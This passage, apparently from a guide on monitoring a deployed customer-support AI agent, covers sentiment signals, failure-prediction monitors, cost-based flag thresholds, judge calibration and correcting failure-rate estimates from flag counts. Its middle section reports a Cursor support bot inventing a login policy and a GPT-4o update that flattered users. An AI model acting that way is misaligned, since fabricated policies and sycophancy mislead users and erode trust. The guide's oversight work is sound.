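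That method missed a dissatisfied user who wrote "10 more" and then "5 more", because the user's style hadn't changed. Repetition can also cause false alarms. In the booking study, every kind of detector flagged users as frustrated when they turned down one time slot after another, though many were only negotiating. Detectors would also flag a passenger who rejects four flights before accepting the fifth.

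*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system, developed at Amazon, that turns such signs into a score. It looks for dissatisfied users so that other models can trace the problem to a faulty prompt, tool description or help page. A language model lists the signs it finds in a conversation and gives its confidence in each, from 0 to 1. The system multiplies each confidence by a fixed weight, takes the highest result as the score, and escalates the conversation if the score is at least 0.7.

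| Sign | Weight | Confidence needed to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 1.0 | None, since it always escalates |
| User corrects the agent | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| User rewords, repeats or asks for clarification | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| Negative sentiment, drift from the original request or abandonment | 0.5 | Impossible to reach |

If the model is 90% confident that a passenger has repeated a request, the score is 0.72 and the system escalates the conversation. Swearing at the agent can't raise the score above 0.5, however confident the model is. The system takes the highest score instead of adding the scores up, so a passenger who swears, changes the subject and then gives up still scores at most 0.5. This is inconsistent with another part of the paper, which lists abandonment among the explicit signs that deserve high confidence.

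Ranking corrections above anger makes sense for finding failures, because "The allowance is 20 kg now" gives a reviewer something specific to check, while "this is ridiculous" could refer to the agent, the fare or the weather. But a correction doesn't always mean dissatisfaction. Saito and colleagues found a Japanese user who told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television program but didn't report being dissatisfied. This hardly matters to the airline, because the agent still made a mistake.

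Zhao and colleagues' detector made no errors on 75 synthetic conversations, but neither did a plain prompt asking whether the user was dissatisfied. The conversations were too easy to show whether the weights help.

### Failures that draw no reaction

Abandonment is the hardest sign to interpret, because users leave both when they give up and when they get what they came for. To estimate how often a failure leaves no sign of trouble in the user's messages, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It judged that 63% contained some kind of failure. Of those, 79% had no overt sign of a problem from the user, 12% had visible failures, and 9% were mixed.

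The 79% figure is too high for customer support. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object. When Potts and Sudhof counted only conversations with several user messages, the invisible share fell to 50%. They also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions, and found fewer failures but a similar pattern of invisibility. However, all 2,000 were single-message conversations, so this test can't show how people react to newer models.

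The labels are also uncertain because no user confirmed them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the basic labels when both were given the same short summary of the signs in the conversation, but on 86% when given the full conversations.

In one common type of failure in the study, the agent gives a confident wrong answer and the user accepts it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, help explain why. They interviewed 16 regular users of conversational AI and identified difficulty verifying answers as one of four barriers to useful feedback. For example, a passenger who asks about the baggage allowance because she doesn't know it would find it hard to notice that 23 kg is wrong.

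Suppose half of the airline's 250 daily failures drew some reaction, and 5% of all passengers showed annoyance for any reason, including fees and delays. A perfect detector of annoyance would flag 2,500 conversations, of which at most 125 would contain a failure. Its precision would be at most 5%, which is ten times better than picking conversations at random but well below the 23% of the check described at the start.

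### Alerting before the conversation ends

A check that runs overnight comes too late to help a user during the conversation. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that estimates after every turn whether a conversation will fail, then either raises an alert or waits. They trained it on past conversations labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark where the failed ones went wrong.

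Most failed conversations look ordinary for a long time. Baidya and colleagues had three language models reread failed conversations and rate how relevant each turn was to the outcome. In a set of customer-support conversations, only 4.7% of turns were highly relevant, and the first one came on average 73% of the way through. Across all five datasets, which included agents using software tools, the first highly relevant turn came between 59% and 84% of the way through.

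The monitor therefore combines two estimates. The first uses the whole conversation so far. The second concentrates on the few most informative turns, and is more accurate than the first but responds later. The company can adjust how much accuracy it gives up for earlier alerts without retraining the monitor.

The monitor's highest accuracy on the support conversations was 87.4%, about the same as the 87.2% of a large language model that estimated the risk after each turn. The monitor's main advantage was its cost of about $0.0000075 per decision, compared with about two cents for GPT-5.2. It was also faster, taking 34 milliseconds per decision compared with 3.6 seconds. If the airline's conversations had five turns each, the small monitor would cost less than $2 a day and GPT-5.2 about $5,000.

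An accuracy of 87.4% would still be too low for the airline to alert someone every time the monitor flags a conversation. If the monitor misjudged good conversations as often as bad ones, it would raise almost 6,300 false alerts a day. It would also miss many of the failures that earlier checks look for, because the failures in the support data were mainly unresolved problems, poor handovers and users who left early. A conversation in which a passenger is told the wrong baggage allowance but leaves satisfied could easily count as a success.

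### Complaints at Cursor and approval at OpenAI

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Goldman (2025) reported in the *Fortune* article *A customer support AI went rogue* that those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam", an AI bot, saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. No such policy existed. According to eWeek, the email described the supposed limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

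The failure became widely known because a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit. Other users complained, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then acknowledged an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

The complaints exposed an invented policy, but only after the story had spread in public, outside the range of a check on support conversations. A sentiment check on the replies to Sam might have picked up the anger earlier. It couldn't have shown that the policy was false, because customers would have been just as angry about a real one, but a cluster of complaints about the same policy would still have been a good reason for someone at Cursor to look it up. A groundedness check, which flags unsupported statements, could have caught the first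 email, since no company document contained the policy.

User approval misled OpenAI in the same month. On April 24 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had passed review, but it made the model flatter users, reinforce their anger and encourage impulsive decisions, a tendency to please that developers call "sycophancy". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

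Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

A chart of user sentiment could have shown an improvement while the model was getting worse. Checking the tone of the model's own messages for flattery and easy agreement would have been a better test, and OpenAI has since said it is adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Still, user feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the two days after the release, when it recognized the problem. The company also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas ratings can favor agreeable answers.

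The airline could run into the same problem if an update made its agent promise refunds too freely. Passengers' messages would become more positive until the refunds failed to arrive, so an unexplained rise in positive messages would be a reason to check the refund records.

### What a sentiment flag should trigger

The airline can safely use sentiment to decide when to offer a passenger help from a human. A passenger who is furious or has asked the same question three times may need that help even if the agent has applied every rule correctly, and a mistaken offer wastes only some staff time.

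When a user corrects the agent, the system should check the facts. If a passenger writes that the baggage allowance is now 20 kg, software can compare the claim with the current rules, and a reviewer can fix the help page if the passenger is right. This would catch an error that a groundedness check missed because it relied on the old page. A sudden rise in complaints about one subject also warrants an alert, even if no single message does.

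Sentiment shouldn't decide the dispute. If anger alone led the agent to reverse a refusal, passengers would soon learn to be angry, and the airline would pay refunds that its rules forbid. The airline also shouldn't count angry conversations as failures before someone has checked them, or skip other checks on a conversation because the passenger said thank you. The passenger who thanks the agent for a 23 kg allowance may not discover the mistake until she reaches the airport.

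## Setting the threshold for flagging a single output

Many checks return a score, and the airline has to decide how high the score must be before someone reads the conversation. A lower threshold catches more failures but also sends reviewers more conversations with nothing wrong in them. The best threshold depends on the cost of a review and the value of catching a failure.

### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs the airline $2, for three minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour, and catching a failure is worth $40 on average. The value of a catch includes only the harm that a reviewer can still prevent, for example by correcting an answer before the passenger acts on it.

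If an output has probability p of being a failure, reviewing it gains p × $40 on average. The review costs $2 whatever the reviewer finds. The airline therefore comes out ahead when

p × $40 > $2, or p > $2 / $40 = 5%

In general, a company should flag an output when the probability that it is a failure exceeds the cost of a review divided by the value of catching a failure.

It can be right to flag an output that has only a 5% chance of being a failure. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of the rule and explains that it can be best to act on the less likely possibility. Its example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though the transaction is probably legitimate.

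The same reasoning applies in medicine. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, describe a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at 20% are 4 to 1. At the airline, a false flag loses $2 and a true flag gains $38 after the cost of the review. That 19-to-1 ratio again gives a threshold of 5%.

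True flags also cost $2 to review, which is easy to forget. Elkan warns that people often measure different costs from different starting points and get contradictory figures. If the airline counted the review cost only for false flags, it would calculate a threshold of 2 / (2 + 40), or 4.8%, which is close enough to the correct 5%. But if a review cost $20, the same mistake would give 33% instead of the correct 50%.

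### The least certain flag

The cost rule applies to each output separately, so it doesn't set a target for the precision of all flags together. Suppose the airline compares its original threshold with a stricter one that flags 40% of failures and 0.1% of sound conversations.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 150 | 100 |
| False flags | about 498 | about 50 |
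| Precision | 23% | 67% |
| Value of catches | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of reviews | about $1,300 | about $300 |
| Net value per day | about $4,700 | about $3,700 |

The stricter threshold has nearly three times the precision of the original but is worth $1,000 a day less. The original threshold adds about 498 flags, of which 50 (10%) are real failures, so each extra catch takes about ten reviews. Those reviews cost $20 and a catch is worth $40, so the added flags are worth more than they cost to review. If a catch were worth less than $20, the stricter threshold would be better.

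The average chance of failure among the added flags can also be misleading. If some have a 20% chance and others only 2%, the airline should set the threshold between the two groups.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* shows how quickly the value of extra flags can fall. Its classifier screened for false success, which occurred in about 7% of the conversations.

| Share flagged | Precision of all flags | Precision of the flags just added |
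|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 72% |
| 10% | 50% | about 28% |
| 20% | 31% | about 12% |

The last column follows from the other two. In 1,000 conversations, the first 50 flags catch about 36 failures, the next 50 catch about 14, and the next 100 catch only about 12. At the airline's costs, reviewing that last group would still be worthwhile on average, but a company with a 20% threshold should stop after the first 100 flags.

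### When a score of 5% means 5%

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed failure rates. For example, about 5% of the outputs with a score of 5% should be failures. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, prove that with calibrated scores the cost rule has the lowest expected cost of any rule that uses only the score. They also point out that calibration describes groups of decisions and guarantees nothing about a single one.

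Model judges often give badly calibrated scores. In one test in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs of responses and stated the probability that the first was better. In one group of pairs, the stated probability averaged 69%, but the first response was better only 46% of the time. Across all the groups, the stated probabilities differed from the observed rates by an average of 12 percentage points. The probabilities that the judge internally assigned to its possible verdicts were off by an average of 27 points.

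The airline can correct its scores by having reviewers label a sample of outputs, grouping the sample by score and replacing each score with the failure rate in its group. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), the scores need to be accurate only at the threshold, and elsewhere they only need to be in the right order. If the cost of a review or the value of catching a failure changes, the threshold moves, and the airline has to check that the scores are accurate there.

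By a formula that Brom and Weigang use, reviewers would have to label at least 58 outputs from a group, and find no failures, before the airline could be 95% sure that the group's failure rate was below 5%.

Small samples also make companies more likely to choose a threshold that looked good only by luck. Brom and Weigang tested this on rules that let software act alone when its confidence passes a threshold, with a promise that a certain share of those decisions will be right. The simplest method, which picks the lowest threshold that reaches the promised share in the labelled sample, fell short of that share in 147 of 190 evaluations. Learn then Test, a method that requires a statistical safety margin, reached it in all 190. On newly collected data, however, the methods with a safety margin still fell short in two of six cases.

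The labels should come from the airline's own conversations. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this when setting the threshold for sending a case from a cheap judge to a stronger one. A threshold set on one kind of text may not suit another, just as the Grounding Probes lost accuracy on dialogue. When Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev on requests in English, it met its guarantee of 95% accuracy in only eight of 51 other language settings. Ordinary typing errors also caused thresholds to miss guarantees they had met on clean text, which matters for an airline whose passengers write from their phones.

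### When the number of reviewers is fixed

The cost rule assumes that the airline can pay for every worthwhile review. In practice, it may have one reviewer, who can read 160 conversations in an eight-hour day. The software can sort the day's conversations by score and send the reviewer the 160 most suspicious. The threshold is then the score of the last one sent.

This method needs only a correct ranking, so it works with uncalibrated scores. At the airline, one reviewer could handle the 150 or so flags from the stricter threshold. The original threshold's 648 flags would take about 32 hours to review, enough work for four people.

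The cost rule can still show whether the airline has too few reviewers. Three more people would cost about $1,000 a day and catch 50 more failures worth $2,000 in total, so hiring them would make sense. It wouldn't make sense if the extra flags contained only ten failures, which would be worth $400.

The length of a fixed queue doesn't show whether failures have become more common. If a faulty update tripled the number of failures, the reviewer would still receive 160 conversations. On a very good day, the reviewer would spend hours on conversations that are nearly all sound. The airline should therefore also count how many conversations exceed a fixed score.

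### Precision when failures are rare

The precision formula given earlier is easier to use as a ratio of true flags to false ones:

true flags / false flags = (sensitivity / false positive rate) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

At the original threshold, the first fraction, which describes the check, is 60, and the second, which describes the traffic, is 1/199, so the airline's check raises 0.30 true flags for each false one. At the stricter threshold, the first fraction rises to 400, which gives two true flags for each false one and a precision of 67%.

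Now suppose the airline improves its agent and failures fall from 0.5% to 0.05% of conversations. The original threshold catches 15 of the 25 remaining failures and still raises about 500 false flags, so precision drops to about 3%. Reviewing the flags costs about $1,030 a day for catches worth $600, so the threshold that was the better choice before the agent improved now loses money. The stricter threshold would catch ten failures with about 50 false flags, at a cost of $120 for catches worth $400.

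The old scores are also wrong after such a change, because the check was trained when failures were ten times as common. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting them. An old score of 5% now means about a 0.5% chance that the output is a failure, and an old score of about 35% means a 5% chance. The formula assumes that the remaining failures resemble the old ones. If the airline has fixed the obvious failures and left the subtle ones, it will need new labels.

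*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how prevalence affects tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. Its benchmark has 2,526 reference-list entries, some real and some with errors such as a made-up title or the wrong authors. On one part of the benchmark, where 54% of the entries were faulty, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7% of the faulty entries and 41.1% of the real ones, which implies a precision of about 71%.

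Kim and colleagues then estimated precision for a conference where 2% of references are faulty. They consider that rate realistic, although there is little published evidence on the true rate. GPT-5.1's precision would be 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags would be false. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% of faulty references, but it flagged just 5.0% of real ones, so its precision would be 16.3%, the best among the independent tools.

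A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision. The simplest tool, which only looks up each reference's digital identifier, wrongly flagged just 4.3% of real entries. But it caught only 21.8% of the faulty ones, so if 2% of entries were faulty, its precision would be 9.4%. At any given prevalence, the tool with the highest ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate has the highest precision.

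### How MagicSchool reduced its false flags

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how staff at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, tried to fix the same problem in their own checks. The company uses model judges to look for faults such as false claims, excessive praise and answers that do a student's work. The checks run after the AI has responded, and analysts use the flags to decide whether to change the product. A separate system handles urgent safety concerns.

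Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and raised 140,000 flags. The company then had a second model re-examine those flags, and the second model did not corroborate 94% of them. Most flags therefore depended on which model did the judging, though some of the uncorroborated flags may have been correct, since the second model could also be wrong.

In another incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the check for factual accuracy, and the share of outputs that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The company had to investigate to establish that its own product hadn't changed. Kim and colleagues saw a smaller shift in a hosted model, Claude Opus 4.7, which wrongly flagged 7.2% of real references in May and 15.4% in September. If its sensitivity stayed the same, this would roughly halve its precision at 2% prevalence. A company that depends on a vendor's model should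 therefore retest it on labelled examples whenever it changes, and at intervals even when no change is announced.

MagicSchool made three changes to 21 of its checks:

- For 16 checks, the same judge now reads an output up to three, four or five times, depending on the check. The output fails only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, so most outputs need only one call. Outputs with mixed verdicts go into a separate record with lower priority.
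- The company chose a judge model for each check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics. Claude Haiku 4.5 runs one cheaper check.
- Staff softened many of the written criteria. Depending on the check, a failure now has to be unambiguous, affect most of the response, or be apparent from the response as a whole instead of from one item on a list.

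The check for excessive praise, for example, could originally fail a response for three phrases of praise close together, which caught warm but useful feedback. It now requires at least five, and the praise must also visibly crowd out the educational content.

The staff tested these changes on two sets of artificial examples. They used 2,482 difficult requests with ordinary responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to measure how often the checks raised flags, and 570 responses with severe, obvious failures to see whether the softened checks still caught them. They rejected one proposed version of the student-safety check because it passed a response that ignored a student's distress.

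| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 2,482 responses | 4,002 | 88 |
| True flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by check | 73.3% to 100% | 100% for every check |

The first number exceeds 2,482 because several checks can flag the same response. The 21 checks produced about 52,000 verdicts in all, so the 45 remaining false flags give a false positive rate of about 0.09% per verdict. The airline's stricter threshold has almost the same rate.

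The softer criteria produced more true flags partly because the team also made the wording stricter for some failures it particularly wanted to catch. The two counts also came from different audits. Staff reviewed all 88 later flags by hand, but they used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 earlier ones and reviewed only the rest. Those rules may have dismissed some real failures. But even 43 more true flags would have left the earlier precision under 2%, so the improvement is too large for the different audits to explain.

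Other limits make it hard to predict how the checks would perform on real traffic. Rohlfs and colleagues tuned them on the same 2,482 responses they used to report the improvement, with no separate test set. The examples were also artificial and deliberately difficult, so both failures and false flags may be less common in real conversations. They don't report the checks' precision on real conversations after the changes.

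The perfect score on severe failures is also weaker than it looks, because the team kept only failures that several model judges had already agreed on when it built the set, so later judges were likely to catch them too. Some checks had few examples. A check that catches all 12 of its examples could still have a true sensitivity of 73.5%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Nobody measured how many moderate or borderline failures the new versions miss.

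Five other checks, which tested whether responses followed instructions, never became precise enough to deploy. Each had to look for any violation of long, changing sets of instructions from the company, the product and the user. At their best settings, they flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the 2,482 responses. A check that flagged 2.2% of the airline's conversations would add about 1,100 a day to the queue. Rohlfs and colleagues concluded that it would be better to choose the most important instructions and write a separate check for each. For the airline, this favors separate checks on consent or visa advice over a single check on the whole policy.

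### Why unanimous judges help less than expected

MagicSchool changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much the repeated judges contributed. An early test gives a rough idea of their effect. For three important checks, the team kept the criteria the same but ran the judge three times instead of once, and flagged an output only if all three runs failed it. The number of flags fell by about 40% on average.

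The reduction should have been far larger if the runs made independent mistakes. Three independent runs that each wrongly flagged 2% of sound outputs would all flag the same one only 0.0008% of the time. The same model with the same criteria tends to repeat its mistakes on a given output, so repetition removes mainly the random errors. Judging by the team's records, rewriting the criteria improved precision the most. Five of the 21 checks still use a single run, including one for reading level whose flag rate fell from 11.28% to zero.

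Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

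When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may reflect real ambiguity. Still, a unanimous verdict can be much less certain than it seems.

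Requiring agreement between runs also increases missed failures. If a judge catches a kind of failure 90% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all catch it only 59% of the time. The loss is smaller when the runs tend to agree, but then requiring agreement also removes fewer false flags.

Kim and colleagues measured this tradeoff with three databases of scientific papers. Flagging a reference if any database lacked it caught 83.5% of faulty references but also flagged 72.9% of real ones. Flagging it only if all three lacked it made each flag more reliable, reducing the false positive rate to 4.9%, but caught only 25.1% of faulty references. An airline that required its checks to agree should compare the value of catching the failures it would miss with the cost of the reviews it would avoid.

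### Severe failures and low thresholds

The $40 value of a catch is an average, and some failures do much more damage. If the agent is about to send a large refund to the wrong account, stopping it might be worth $1,000. A review costs $2, so the airline should review any large refund that has at least a 0.2% chance of going to the wrong account. For an awkwardly worded reply, where a catch might be worth $10, the threshold is 20%.

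The airline can therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of failure, or for each transaction. Elkan does the latter in the credit card example, where approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the amount of the purchase. A single threshold would send reviewers too many awkward replies and too few dangerous refunds.

For citation checks, Kim and colleagues similarly favor tools with few false flags when failures are rare and reviewers are scarce, and tools that catch more when a miss would do serious harm or people will review every flag anyway. They also recommend treating a flag as a prompt for human review, because a false flag amounts to a wrongful accusation that a named author invented a source.

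Rohlfs and colleagues judged that wasting attention on false flags was worse for them than missing the failures their stricter checks might miss. That was reasonable for flags that inform later product changes, but they say the same setup would be wrong for a system that protects users directly.

A very low threshold works only if the check can distinguish between small probabilities. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, and Brom and Weigang found that about three quarters of its answers gave one option exactly 1.00. A score like that can't distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.4% risk. The airline would do better to define the dangerous group with a rule, such as refunds over $500 to a card that didn't pay for the ticket, and review all of them. If there are 20 a day, the reviews cost $40 a day, and preventing one $1,000 loss every 25 days would cover that cost.

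### Interrupting someone or adding to a queue

Most flags can wait in a queue. If each of the airline's 648 daily flags interrupted a person, one would arrive about every two minutes, day and night.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide by engineers who run the company's services, separates urgent alerts, called pages, from tickets and emails. A page should concern an urgent problem that a person can act on and that takes thought to handle. According to the guide, people can react urgently only a few times a day before they become fatigued. Frequent false alarms can also lead them to skim or ignore alerts.

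The cost rule can be extended to this choice by looking at what the airline would lose by waiting. Suppose an interruption costs $30 more than a review from the queue, because it breaks into other work. An interruption is worthwhile when

probability of failure × value lost by waiting > $30

If the agent may have just sent $1,500 to the wrong card and the airline can stop the payment only within the next hour, the airline should interrupt someone once the probability of an error reaches 2%. If the possible error is a wrong baggage allowance for a flight in three weeks, waiting until tomorrow does almost no harm, so the airline shouldn't interrupt anyone even if it is certain that the answer is wrong.

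A 2% threshold could still produce more interruptions than one person can handle, since up to 49 in 50 of the least certain interruptions would be false. The limit of a few interruptions a day then works like a fixed number of reviewers, so only the cases where delay is likely to do the most harm should interrupt someone. The rest can go to the top of the queue.

Google gives an example of what happens without such a limit. The team that ran Bigtable, one of its database systems, received emails when the service came close to missing its performance target and pages when it did miss. The team got so many alerts that it spent much of its time looking for the few that mattered, and it often missed problems that affected users. The engineers temporarily relaxed the target and turned off the email alerts, which gave them time to fix the underlying faults.

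The guide also advises automating any response that is always the same. If the airline's staff always hold a suspicious refund and ask the passenger to confirm the card, the software could do both itself. The check would then act as a guard, and a false flag would delay a legitimate refund, so the airline would have to account for that delay when setting the threshold.

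## Setting alerts on failure rates over time

More than three quarters of the airline's flags are false, so a single flag is weak evidence of a failure. The number of flags per day is more informative. Conversations without failures produce roughly the same number of false flags each day, so a sharp rise in the total means that something has changed, possibly the agent, the passengers' questions or the check itself.

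### Estimating the failure rate from the flag rate

The flag rate is the share of all conversations that the check flags. It includes both the failures that the check catches and the sound conversations that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

At the airline, this is 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995, or 1.295%, which gives about 648 flags a day. That is 2.6 times the true failure rate of 0.5%, so the airline can't report the flag rate as its failure rate. It can recover the failure rate by rearranging the formula:

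prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In this example, the corrected failure rate is (0.01295 − 0.01) / (0.6 − 0.01), or 0.5%. This formula, called the Rogan-Gladen correction, comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who have a disease.

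The airline can measure a change in the failure rate even if it doesn't know the check's sensitivity. If it assumes a sensitivity of 40% when the true figure is 60%, it would estimate a failure rate of 0.76% today and 1.51% after failures had doubled. Both estimates are too high, but the second is still about twice the first.

A wrong false positive rate distorts the estimate more. If the check flagged only 480 conversations one day, the formula would give a failure rate of −0.07%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that an impossible estimate means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed rate. Chance can produce a slightly negative estimate in a small sample, but not a drop this large in flagged conversations, so the airline would have to remeasure the false positive rate.

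### When failures double

If a faulty update doubles the failure rate to 1%, the flag rate becomes 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.59%, and the check raises 795 flags a day. Flags rise by only 23% because most flags are false, and the number of false flags barely changes.

To decide whether 148 extra flags could be chance, the airline needs to know how much the count normally varies. If conversations are independent, its standard deviation is

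√(conversations × flag rate × (1 − flag rate)) = √(50,000 × 0.01295 × 0.98705) ≈ 25

The rise is therefore about 5.8 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. The airline could raise an alert on the first day, even though no single flag shows that anything unusual has happened.

With a random 10% sample, the same update would raise the daily count from about 65 to 80. The standard deviation is 8, so the rise is only about 1.8 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large about one day in 30. Over a week, however, the extra flags add up faster than the random variation does, and the rise reaches 4.9 standard deviations. Sampling here saves money but delays detection by a few days.

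Real traffic varies more than this calculation assumes. A snowstorm, for example, can bring many angry passengers and unusual refund requests in one day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily swings in measurements at Pinterest, the image-sharing company, often came less from sampling than from labelling problems and changes in topic. If the standard deviation of the airline's count were 60 flags instead of 25, a doubling of failures would raise the count by only 2.5 standard deviations. Checking more conversations wouldn't fix this. The airline should calculate the standard deviation from its own past counts and compare similar days, such as Mondays with Mondays.

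### When the check changes and the agent doesn't

If the agent's failure rate stays the same but the check's false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.3%, the check raises about 797 flags a day, almost exactly as many as when failures double.

| | Normal day | Failures double | False positive rate rises to 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 648 | 795 | 797 |
| Real failures among them | 150 | 300 | 150 |
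| Precision | 23% | 38% | 19% |
| Failure rate by the correction, using the old error rates | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't help, because it attributes every extra flag to the agent.

Sometimes the check itself has changed, as MagicSchool's did when a vendor upgraded the judge model. The airline can reduce this risk by pinning the judge, which means requesting a fixed version of the model instead of the newest one. Dobi and colleagues pin versions where they can. Vendors eventually retire old versions, so the airline will still have to switch, but it can choose when and run both versions on the same conversations first.

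It can also keep the conversations from one normal day and run the check on them again after an alert. Since the conversations are the same, a rise from 648 flagged to 797 would mean that the check has changed. This test needs no human labels, but it needs a large set. In a set of 1,000 conversations, the same change would raise the count only from 13 to 16, which a judge's ordinary inconsistency could explain.

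Rerunning the check on old conversations won't reveal errors it makes only on new ones. If the airline introduces a fare without updating the check, the check may flag correct answers about that fare while its results on last month's conversations stay the same. A reviewer therefore has to read some of the new flags. In a random sample of 100, the reviewer would find about 38 real failures if failures had doubled, but only about 19 if the false positive rate had risen instead. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large, and the reading would take five hours and cost $200. An airline whose reviewers already read every flag can chart the number of confirmed failures instead.

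The alert can also miss a real increase in failures. If an update doubled the failures but halved the share that the check detects, the check would raise about 645 flags and the chart would look normal. Reviewers would find the problem only by checking a sample of unflagged conversations.

### Uncertainty in the check's own error rates

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, which are estimated from limited samples of labelled cases. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African study tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test had correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating the false positive rate from only 32 people.

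Using Rogan and Gladen's variance formula, the airline can calculate its own uncertainty:

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − P)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + P² × s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²

F is the flag rate, P the prevalence, f the false positive rate and s the sensitivity. The check has scored n conversations, and its error rates come from n₀ conversations labelled as sound and n₁ labelled as failures.

Suppose the airline has labelled 1,000 sound conversations and 100 failures. Its corrected failure rate of 0.5% would have a standard error of 0.54 points, so the true rate could be from near zero to about 1.6%. Uncertainty in the false positive rate accounts for 97% of the variance, so checking more traffic would barely reduce the error. The airline would do better to read 1,000 random conversations and count the failures, which would give a standard error of 0.22 points.

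*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to model judges. Its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and it uses a small pilot sample to decide how many outputs of each kind people should label. In one example, an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labels. That is often enough to compare two models on a benchmark, but the airline has to measure changes of a few tenths of a percentage point. The airline should label about 40 sound conversations for every failure, according to the variance formula.

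Reviewers can estimate the false positive rate much more efficiently by reading a random sample of flags than by reading random sound conversations, 99% of which the check passed correctly. If 77% of 200 sampled flags are false, then about 499 of the day's 648 flags are false. Dividing 499 by the day's sound conversations, just under 50,000, gives a false positive rate of 1%, give or take 0.08 percentage points.

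Lee and colleagues also compare the correction with prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative. It measures the average gap between human and judge labels in a small sample and subtracts that gap from the judge's overall rate. At the airline, the judge's rate is 1.295% and the true rate is 0.5%, so the gap is 0.795 points. If failures later doubled to 1%, the flag rate would rise to 1.59%, and the basic version of the method would subtract the old gap and estimate a failure rate of 0.8%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give the correct rate of 1%, because a change in the failure rate doesn't by itself change how often the check catches failures.

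In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. They convert the limit into a flag rate, then subtract a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose the airline wants to show that its agent fails in less than 1% of conversations, with at most a 5% risk of passing an agent that is at the limit. If the airline knew the check's error rates exactly, the agent's flag rate of 1.295% would pass, because it is below the required 1.50%. If the airline had to estimate those error rates from the 1,100 labelled conversations, the flag rate would have to be below 1.06%, and the agent would not pass even though its true failure rate is half the limit. In the paper's own comparisons, every practical method also did worse than a version given the judge's true error rates.

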